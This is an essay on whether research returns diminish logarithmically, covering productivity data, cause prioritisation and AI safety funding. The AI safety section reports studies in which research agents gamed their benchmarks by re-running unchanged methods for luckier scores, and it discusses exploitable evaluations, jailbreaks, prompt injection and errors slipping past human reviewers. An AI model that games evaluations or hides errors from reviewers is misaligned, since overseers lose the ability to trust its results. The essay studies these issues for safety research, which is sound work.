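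Good inventions may also spread too slowly. Asterisk cites research by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that the average firm's productivity kept growing as before, but less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. In *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation where one of Fort's co-authors works, also cites studies showing that ideas spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, and that market leaders are more likely to have political connections and less likely to innovate. Another study it cites found that federal regulation alone can't explain why the economy became less dynamic.

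Slow adoption could help explain weak growth in national productivity. It can't explain why some mathematical conjectures stay open for a century, and it probably doesn't explain the rising cost of each doubling in chip density, since manufacturers adopted denser chips quickly. How much slow adoption matters therefore depends on whether progress means discovery or its economic effects.

### What would change if AI systems did the research?

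Fishing out depends on the problems, so it should persist whoever works on them, but the burden of knowledge and selection depend on the researchers. A company can train one AI model and copy it, and each copy needs no further education and is as able as the original. A reader commenting on the Economic Innovation Group's essay notes that AI systems can transfer everything they have learned by sharing their weights, the numbers set during training.

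OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematics results gives this argument some support. One agent produced nearly all of the results, while a human mathematician would need years of study to work on so many problems. But the agent's success rate was low, and the cost of the solved problems varied hugely, which suggests that difficulty remains a serious limit even when training and talent don't vary.

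Human researchers differ in what they know and try, whereas copies of one AI model may all fail in the same way. This may be why GPT-5 had little to gain from more attempts at the same mathematics problems. Doubling the number of copies could therefore add much less than doubling the number of people, unless the copies pursue different approaches.

The Economic Innovation Group argues that AI researchers might not bring a productivity boom even if they have many more ideas, because companies still have to adopt those ideas. This is a reason to forecast economic growth cautiously, but it matters much less for research whose results are useful as soon as they are published.

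Removing a human limit would also raise research productivity once, but it wouldn't stop the decline caused by problems getting harder. If AI systems reversed the entire fall in ability that Ekerdt and Wu estimate, productivity would roughly double. In chip research, productivity still falls by about 5.6 percent a year after correcting for ability. If chip density kept growing at its old pace, that decline would cancel the gain in about 12 years. To sustain higher productivity for longer, the AI systems would have to keep improving as the remaining problems got harder.

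## How does the logarithmic assumption set priorities between causes?

A donor can use the logarithmic formula to compare causes without knowing why returns diminish. The donor needs two numbers for each cause, R and k, because the marginal return is k/R. R is the cause's cumulative spending, and k measures the value of a fixed proportional increase in that spending, so a 1 percent increase is worth about k/100.

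Suppose two causes have the same k, but one has received $10 million in total and the other $1 billion. Raising the total by 1 percent does the same amount of good in both, but costs $100,000 in the less-funded cause and $10 million in the other. An extra dollar therefore does 100 times as much good in the less-funded cause.

This ratio assumes that the logarithmic relationship holds from $10 million to $1 billion. If both causes lay on the same square-root curve, the ratio would be 10. The ratio also depends on k as much as on R, so if the same percentage increase in funding were worth 100 times as much in the larger cause, the smaller one would have no advantage.

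Equal k is a strong assumption. If funders always gave to the cause where a dollar did the most good, they would push k/R towards the same value everywhere, and a small budget would only mean that k was low. Choosing causes by their size therefore works only to the extent that other funders don't do the same. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes equalising marginal returns as one of two frameworks that guide the foundation Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025).

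### How does 80,000 Hours score neglectedness?

The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours thinks they do fail, for example because society undervalues future generations. Its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores each problem on scale, solvability and neglectedness. Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do, solvability is the share of the problem that doubling direct effort would solve, and neglectedness is higher the less people already spend on it. Two points represent a factor of ten, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. A problem that receives $10 million a year scores 8 for neglectedness, and one that receives $1 billion scores 4.

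Scale and solvability together give the value of a doubling, so they correspond to k. In 2017, 80,000 Hours replaced a qualitative score for solvability with this definition.

80,000 Hours scores neglectedness because people take the best opportunities first, and it says theory and evidence suggest returns "most likely diminish logarithmically". Taking the best opportunities first supports diminishing returns of any kind, so the size of the neglectedness score depends entirely on the logarithmic claim. Under a square-root law, a hundredfold difference in spending would change the score by two points instead of four. This matters because 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when total scores differ by at least four points.

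It also warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better. This happens when people mistakenly combine the budget of one part of a cause with the scale of the whole. If someone divides a $1 billion cause into 100 similar parts, each part has $10 million behind it, but doubling the effort on one part is worth a hundredth as much as doubling the effort on the whole. Both k and R fall 100-fold, so k/R stays the same and the formula itself doesn't favour the narrower problem.

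The scores use annual spending, but the formula uses cumulative spending. A cause that spends $10 million a year has spent $500 million in total if its budget has always grown by 2 percent a year, but only $50 million if it has grown by 20 percent. If k is the same for both, the next dollar adds ten times as much progress in the fast-growing cause, yet both causes score 8. Whether the equal scores are an error depends on how long the added progress lasts.

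### What is it worth to speed up research?

A discovery can bring benefits every year after someone makes it, but if one team doesn't make it now, another probably will later. Cotton-Barratt therefore values extra research by how much further ahead it leaves the field at each future date.

Let cumulative effort grow at a rate g, and suppose a donor adds an amount ΔR today. After t years, the field has Re^(gt) + ΔR behind it instead of Re^(gt). If ΔR is small, the extra progress at that date is

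k log(1 + ΔR/(Re^(gt))) ≈ (k ΔR/R) e^(−gt).

The gain starts at k ΔR/R and shrinks at rate g, because ΔR becomes a smaller share of R as R grows. If k measures benefits per year, the total gain over all future years is k ΔR/(gR). When g is 3 percent, this total is 33 times the first year's gain, and half of it comes within 23 years.

Giving What We Can's *How valuable is medical research?* (2014) reports how Cotton-Barratt applied this result to medicine. He used the figures given earlier, with resources growing by 3 percent a year, so one more year's spending adds 0.6 months (0.05 years) of healthy life per person.

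He guessed that 3 billion people benefit from medical research and that one in 70 of them dies each year. Counting the gain only for those who die in a given year, he estimated about 2 million years of healthy life in the first year and 70 million in total. He put the yearly resources at $600 billion, so each year of healthy life costs about $8,500, with a 90 percent interval of $2,000 to $36,000.

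Giving What We Can concludes that rich countries spend too little on medical research, because Britain's National Health Service will pay up to about $50,000 for the same benefit. It also concludes that the best direct health programmes do more good per dollar than medical research. This second conclusion depends on the details of the estimate, which has a wide interval that doesn't account for uncertainty about the logarithmic assumption itself. The estimate also gives future benefits full weight, and discounting them by 3 percent a year would double the cost to about $17,000.

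The result also helps justify scoring causes by annual spending. In a field that has always grown at rate g, annual spending S equals gR, so the lasting value of an extra dollar is k/S. In the example of two causes that each spend $10 million a year, an extra dollar initially does a tenth as much in the slow-growing cause, but its effect fades at a tenth of the speed, so the totals are equal. With a 3 percent discount rate, an extra dollar would be worth about 2.2 times as much in the fast-growing cause, because more of its benefits come early.

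The calculation assumes that other funders don't react. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that new money could attract other funders by showing that a field is worthwhile, or drive them away by using up the best opportunities. He adopts the assumption because it is simple and could be wrong in either direction.

### Who else assumes logarithmic returns?

Open Philanthropy has said that it tends to treat returns to grantmaking "as logarithmic by default", according to *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The foundation cited Cotton-Barratt's model of research problems. But for grants by the charity evaluator GiveWell, it used a different curve in 2021, in which the marginal return falls as 1/R^0.375. Under that curve, a dollar in the $10 million cause would do only 5.6 times as much good as one in the $1 billion cause.

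The post shows that the right exponent depends on how much money opportunities can absorb at each level of cost-effectiveness. Suppose opportunities with a cost-effectiveness above q can absorb an amount of money proportional to 1/q^α. If donors fund the best opportunities first, the marginal return after they have spent R is proportional to 1/R^(1/α). Returns are logarithmic only if α = 1, which means that opportunities at least ten times as cost-effective can absorb a tenth as much money. If the marginal return instead falls as 1/R^0.375, they can absorb only about 1/460 as much.

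In the comments, Cotton-Barratt says he still favours his own model for the difficulty of research breakthroughs, but that the post's model may fit funding opportunities better, because there could be a lot of mediocre research to fund. This seems right, so a donor shouldn't assume that a curve for discoveries also fits grants.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) assumes logarithmic returns to effort and argues that solvability then can't vary much between problems. Its baseline is a problem that one doubling of effort has a 10 percent chance of solving. A problem ten times less solvable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same chance, and the essay argues that most problems that are solvable at all are easier than that. One doubling would solve a problem ten times more solvable, but such opportunities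 are rare. Problems that nobody knows how to approach, such as teleportation, are an exception.

The essay cites Cotton-Barratt's work and the evidence on mathematical conjectures. Its argument is that if the number of mathematicians grows exponentially and they prove a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year, returns must be roughly logarithmic. This is true only while most of the conjectures remain open, because progress on a fixed list eventually levels off.

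### What happens in very small fields?

At R = 0, the formula gives the first dollar infinite value. The usual fix replaces log R with log(R + R₀), where R₀ represents useful work people have already done outside the field. The marginal return becomes k/(R + R₀), which can't exceed k/R₀. The table applies the same R₀ to both causes in the original example and compares the $1 billion cause with a cause that has received nothing.

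| R₀ | Value of a dollar in the $10 million cause, relative to the $1 billion cause | Value of the first dollar in an empty cause, relative to the $1 billion cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | infinite |
| $1 million | 91 | 1,001 |
| $10 million | 50.5 | 101 |
| $100 million | 10 | 11 |
| $1 billion | 2 | 2 |

R₀ hardly matters when it is far smaller than R, but in a new field it can determine the whole answer. It is as hard to estimate as the earlier experience behind an experience curve.

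Published models use cruder corrections. 80,000 Hours assumes that every problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise. Max Dalton, who studied neglected-disease research as an intern with Cotton-Barratt, added $1 million to each disease's recorded annual funding. This barely changes the estimated return for diarrhoeal diseases, which received about $127 million a year, but it would cut the estimate about 11-fold for a disease with $100,000 of recorded funding.

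Both corrections allow for money that surveys miss, but the relevant work in neighbouring fields may be much larger. Most progress against ageing, for example, probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. 80,000 Hours accounts for such work by lowering the solvability score, which has the same effect as including R₀. If a field has spent $10 million and R₀ is $100 million, doubling the field's spending raises the relevant total by 9 percent and is worth about an eighth as much as it would be without the outside work.

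Another way to avoid giving the first dollar infinite value is to specify which dollar is being compared. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, for example, compares the 100 millionth dollar spent on foods that don't depend on sunlight with spending on AI safety.

None of these corrections helps when the first dollars achieve almost nothing. A commenter on the essay about solvability calls the logarithm "essentially an ignorance prior", a default for someone who knows nothing about the structure of a problem. When COVID-19 emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million clearly wouldn't have produced and distributed one, while doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. Another commenter considered recommending adaptation to extreme heat as a cause, but couldn't find any organisations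 to fund. In cases like these, returns increase at first, and a very small budget can be a sign that extra money will do little.

### Where does k come from?

Research productivity data can't be used to estimate k, because they measure progress in different units in different fields. For example, the gains in chip density and corn yields per doubling of research effort don't show which doubling benefited people more.

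Even when progress is measured in years of life, someone has to judge how much of it research caused. In the medical estimate, life expectancy was rising by two years per decade, but Cotton-Barratt credited research with only half a year of healthy life, within a range of 0.15 to 1.5 years. The estimate of k therefore has the same tenfold uncertainty.

For a problem that nobody has solved, there is no past trend to use. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, instead derives the value of a proportional increase from three guesses:

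k = bp/log M,

where b is the yearly benefit of a solution and p is the probability of finding one before cumulative effort has grown by a factor of M. His example is nuclear fusion, with a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, a 50 percent chance of success by the time effort has grown 100-fold, and spending of $5 billion a year. Dividing k by annual spending gives a return of about $22 per dollar.

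Cotton-Barratt is reassured that the logarithm in the denominator limits the effect of underestimating the effort needed. If fusion needed 10,000 times the effort for the same chance of success, the return would still be $11. But the logarithm doesn't limit the effect of errors in b and p, and lowering p, the chance of success, to 5 percent cuts the return to $2.20.

The same problem affects Dalton's estimates. He estimated that $1,000 of research into diarrhoeal diseases would prevent the loss of 121 years of healthy life, compared with 74 for salmonella and 0.058 for leprosy. The estimated return is about 1.6 times as high for diarrhoeal diseases as for salmonella, and so is the ratio of disease burden to research spending. The estimates therefore mostly reflect how much harm a disease does and how little people spend on researching it. They contain almost no information about how hard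 its remaining scientific problems are. Dalton recommends a more medically informed study before anyone changes their priorities.

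## Do data from mature fields justify a logarithmic model of AI safety work?

AI safety research aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The field is much younger than medicine or crop breeding and has no unit of progress as clear as a bushel or a year of life. People who expect logarithmic returns from it are therefore relying on a theoretical argument, or on an analogy with fields that may be quite different.

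### The case for a logarithm

A logarithmic model can be used without estimating how far a field has progressed, which suits AI safety because nobody knows whether it is a tenth or nine-tenths finished. Cotton-Barratt's model in *Areas of endeavour* also allows problems to be tackled in any of several orders, so the logarithmic assumption doesn't depend on how well researchers in a young field choose them. He would like better models for the beginning and end of a field, but doesn't propose one. A power law would need an exponent and a bounded curve would need a ceiling, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate either for AI safety in advance.

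He applied the logarithm to AI himself in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), which compares safety work for AI arriving within 20 years with work for AI arriving in the 50 years after that. Because people have little idea how hard either problem is, he expects the chance of solving it to be "very approximately linear with the logarithm of the resources". This argument treats each problem as a single task of unknown difficulty, so it depends on uncertainty that spans several orders of magnitude, but not on the field having many separate problems.

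A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar proposal. The essay divided the chance that alignment researchers avert a disaster by the number of researchers, which gives the average impact per researcher, not the impact of adding one. The commenter suggests assuming that each doubling of cumulative effort, adjusted for quality, cuts the risk by a fixed percentage, perhaps 5 to 10 percent. Strictly, this isn't a logarithm, because the risk can never fall below zero. But a tenfold rise in effort would reduce the marginal return to 7 or 8 percent of its old value, compared with 10 percent under a logarithm, so the difference hardly matters. The essay's author responded with a correction in which the impact of each extra researcher decays exponentially, so the total impact is bounded.

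Another commenter accepts that returns are probably logarithmic on average, but doubts that anyone could write down a realistic curve for talent. Even if Chris Olah, a well-known safety researcher, were 100 times as good as anyone else in the field, he might have almost no chance of making AI safe by himself, while an organisation of such people might have a good chance. This is a plausible example of increasing returns, which a logarithm can't describe.

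The discussion of *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (Lifland, 2022), an essay about existential risks, includes more pessimistic views. The journalist Matt Yglesias says that the typical person's return on efforts to reduce the risk from misaligned AI will diminish "at an incredibly rapid pace". Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, thinks the problem is less tractable than 80,000 Hours estimated, given the available funding opportunities. Both views are compatible with logarithmic returns for the field as a whole. One person can run out of useful things to do while the field still has plenty, and low tractability means a small k (the value of a proportional increase in effort), whatever the shape of the curve.

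### Experiments with automated researchers

A direct test of the logarithmic model would record safety effort and its results together. Counts of researchers, spending and papers can measure effort, but a paper is a useful result only if it helps make a system safer. Recent experiments with AI agents come closer to a direct test because they record both the agents' hours and their scores.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports on nine Claude agents that tried to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model's judgements. The task is a proxy for humans supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if trained on correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97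 after 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The paper plots the agents' scores against cumulative hours, but the curve had to flatten as scores approached 1, whatever the returns to further research.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used similar agents on ten failures, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, training a small model and testing it on three to five benchmarks. The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures, largely preserved general ability and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to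 a perfect score, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because the humans had up to eight hours for each idea and couldn't test or revise it.

Chen and colleagues show results as a function of effort but don't fit a returns curve. They plot the best score so far against the number of methods tried, and give figures for two longer runs in which 12 agents worked for a week to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The score rises with both the number of behaviours that improve and the size of the improvements. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the best acceptable score was 11.2 after two hours, 17.1 after one day, 18.3 after three days and 21.6 after seven days. For a model with 72 billion parameters, it was 4.2, 20.2, 38.7 and 38.7 at the same points. The table converts these scores into gains per doubling of cumulative hours.

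| Period | Doublings of cumulative hours | Gain per doubling, 32 billion parameters | Gain per doubling, 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours to 1 day | 3.6 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| 1 day to 3 days | 1.6 | 0.7 | 11.7 |
| 3 days to 7 days | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0 |

Under a logarithmic law, the gains in each column would be equal. For the smaller model, they vary fourfold with no clear trend, and for the larger one, they more than double and then fall to zero. With only one run per model, luck could explain much of this variation, because the best score changes only when an agent beats the record. The results don't support a logarithm, but they are too noisy to rule one out.

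The best score so far can also rise almost logarithmically without any progress. Suppose every method is equally good, but each measured score includes a normally distributed error. The best of 10 scores will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of roughly 150 scores inflates the agents' results. Of the 39 methods that the researchers excluded for cheating, 26 were unchanged methods that agents had re-run in the hope of a luckier score.

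Another experiment suggests that a single approach can yield only limited gains. Chen and colleagues restricted some agents working on flattery to a standard training technique, supervised fine-tuning, with almost any data they liked. These agents closed only 4.5 percent of the gap to a perfect score, even though they tried more methods than agents under any other set of rules. Allowing one more mechanism, which trains the model to stay close to a frozen copy of itself, raised the result to 18.7 percent, and agents with no such restrictions reached 26.4 percent. Each figure comes from a single run. Still, if safety research generally works like this, progress depends heavily on how often researchers find new approaches, which hours of work may predict poorly.

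### Does AI safety fit the model's assumptions?

Cotton-Barratt's model of a field adds up the benefits of solving many separate problems. Parts of AI safety fit this model. For example, a method that stops a chatbot from flattering its users is useful even if the chatbot still leaks personal information. But preventing a catastrophe may require solving several problems at once, and then a model should multiply the chances of solving each one instead of adding up separate benefits.

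Logarithmic returns on each safety problem don't guarantee logarithmic returns on safety as a whole. Suppose that safety requires solving three independent problems, and that each doubling of effort raises the chance of solving each one by 10 percentage points. When each has a 10 percent chance, the chance of solving all three is 0.1 percent. The next doubling raises it to 0.8 percent, and the one after that to 2.7 percent. The final doubling, which takes each chance from 90 to 100 percent, adds 27 percentage points. Even the value of one extra researcher rises as the field grows, until each problem has about a 29 percent chance of being solved.

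The logarithmic model also assumes that solved problems stay solved. AI companies keep replacing their models, so safety researchers may have to solve the same problem repeatedly. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that reduced flattery and some jailbreaks, and Chen and colleagues' agents later worked on both failures again. Encouragingly, their methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones they had trained. Wen and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Of two methods that their agents developed on chat data, one failed on computer code. When they tried a top-performing method on a production model, it improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the margin of error, though they suspect that they applied it badly. If safety results lose their value quickly, past effort overstates how crowded the field is, as it can in crop research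 when old varieties become obsolete.

It is harder to tell whether difficulties are spread evenly over orders of magnitude. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measured, and the agents made progress on all of them within two days, so these failures probably come from the easy end of the range. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment also involves important "fuzzy" tasks, many of which are hard to supervise because people can't reliably tell good work from bad. If those tasks are vastly harder and there are few problems of intermediate difficulty, progress will be rapid until researchers run out of measurable problems, and then almost stop. A logarithm fitted to the early results would then greatly overestimate later progress.

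Benefits may also be too concentrated for the model, which excludes fields where one discovery dominates. One commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* believes that most of the impact will come from a handful of people. The essay argues that someone who doesn't know how good they will be should expect to contribute the mean amount, not the median. That is reasonable for choosing a career, but the field's progress could still come in a few large jumps.

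Data from mature fields are least informative about a field's early years, when a square-root law seemed to fit mathematics and physics better than a logarithm. Cotton-Barratt expects early returns to be higher than the logarithmic model predicts, but they could be lower if the first researchers spend years working out which questions to ask.

Finally, safety researchers may face a deadline, because they need solutions before AI systems become dangerous. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* considers a scenario in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, before the US government makes any major investment in safety research. Any large increase in effort would have to come from more people or agents working at the same time. In the growth models, parallel work has diminishing returns when λ is below 1. With the λ of 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues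 estimated for chess software, doubling the number of researchers for the remaining time would raise their combined contribution by only 31 percent.

Experiments have given mixed results on how much variety helps agents that work in parallel. Wen and colleagues found that agents progressed faster when each started from a different research direction, while agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas. Chen and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, with seven runs of each kind, and found no benefit. Giving the agents five different starting ideas made their methods more varied at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. Some research also takes time no matter how many agents work on it. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an AI system has worked on a task for days, so each test would also take days.

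### Does research progress reduce the risk?

Even if research progress is logarithmic, the risk of catastrophe may not fall in the same way. Suppose researchers prevent a catastrophe only if their progress passes an unknown threshold in time. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a certain range, each step of progress within that range reduces the risk by the same amount, so each doubling of effort also reduces it by a constant amount. If the threshold probably lies near the middle of the range, the middle doublings reduce the risk much more than the first and last ones. Past the end of the range, more research doesn't reduce the risk.

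Benchmark scores can also rise without the model becoming much safer. Chen and colleagues took methods from different positions in their rankings and tested them with Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another (lower scores are safer). For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom of the ranking 8.1, a middling method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in documents that the model reads, the scores in the same order were 8.7, 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking.

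Chen and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. There might be a limit to what can be learned from the benchmarks, the small models might already be close to their safest behaviour, or safety might rise with the logarithm of the benchmark score. Four methods per failure aren't enough to tell which is right. But if safety rose with the logarithm of the score, and the score rose with the logarithm of effort, safety would grow extremely slowly. Going from 100 to 10,000 hours of work would improve it only as much as going from 10 to 100 hours.

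Some safety research could increase the risk. Bowkis and colleagues worry that automated research will contain errors that neither humans nor agents notice, so developers will wrongly believe that a new system is safe. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary of their paper, optimisation pressure would concentrate an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* says that safety research may draw more people into making AI more capable. If such harms grow in proportion to the size of the field while the benefits grow logarithmically, the net benefit peaks and then declines.

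### What counts as effort?

When AI agents do research, the amount of effort depends heavily on whether it is measured in hours or dollars. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the hardware for training models. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore did 240 hours of work for about $960, which would have paid for 6.4 hours of human research. A field that replaced people with agents could increase its hours tenfold while cutting its spending on research labor.

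The value of human effort also depends on how it combines with AI labour. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two possibilities. If human effort H and AI effort A add up, and agents do ten times as much work as people, an extra person achieves an eleventh of what they would without the agents under a logarithmic law. If people mainly direct and judge the agents' work, effective effort is closer to H × A. The logarithm of H × A is log H + log A, so an extra person adds k/H however much AI labour there is.

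Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea, which suggests that agents can replace people at proposing methods. Wen and colleagues, however, think the main bottleneck is now designing evaluations that agents can't exploit, which suggests that human judgement multiplies the value of the agents' work. That bottleneck might not last, since *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that agents could do a huge amount of the work of testing and improving evaluations. Large numbers of agents may also amount to less effort than they seem to. The UK AI Security Institute notes that shared weights and training data may make agents' outputs more alike than those of different people.

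Research that makes AI more capable also contributes to safety. More than half of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed used supervised fine-tuning, which companies also use to make models more useful. Capabilities research also produced the agents. This research is advancing quickly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown.

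Suppose this outside work is worth ten times all past safety effort and stays constant. If safety effort then grows tenfold, the relevant total rises from 11 units to 20, so under a logarithmic law the marginal return falls to 55 percent of its old value. Without the outside work, it would fall to 10 percent. Counting people has the same problem. One commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* counts most of Anthropic's staff as working directly on AI safety, although the company also develops some of the most capable AI models.

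### How much depends on the curve?

The table compares four curves when cumulative safety effort grows tenfold or a hundredfold. The bounded curve's distance from its limit shrinks as R^(−0.5). The last column applies each curve to Cotton-Barratt's comparison between work for AI that arrives soon and work for AI that arrives later.

| Curve | Marginal return after tenfold growth | After hundredfold growth | Value of work on early AI relative to later AI |
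|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 32% | 10% | 1.0 |
| R^0.3 | 20% | 4% | 1.7 |
| Logarithm | 10% | 1% | 3.3 |
| Bounded | 3% | 0.1% | 10 |

Cotton-Barratt collected a few estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the median estimates, AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive soon as later, current work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and the later problem would receive ten times as much total effort. If progress grows logarithmically with effort, work on early AI is worth 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as much as work on later AI. If it grows with the square root of effort, the two are worth about the same. In a second model, where extra work attracts more work in the future, Cotton-Barratt found that work on later AI was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI.

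Whether a donor should keep funding AI safety can also depend on the choice of curve. Suppose a dollar given to AI safety currently does 20 times as much good as a dollar given to another cause, and the good done per dollar by the other cause doesn't change. After cumulative safety effort has grown tenfold, a dollar for AI safety would do 6.3 times as much good as a dollar for the other cause under a square root, 4 times as much under R^0.3 and twice as much under a logarithm. Under the bounded curve it would do 0.6 times as much, so the donor should already have switched to the other cause.

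If cumulative effort grew by 20 percent a year, it would take about 13 years to grow tenfold, but cheap AI labour could make this happen much sooner. Tenfold growth is only 3.3 doublings, too few to distinguish a logarithm from a weak power law without very accurate measurements. Donors would therefore probably have to decide whether to switch before the data could show which curve was right.
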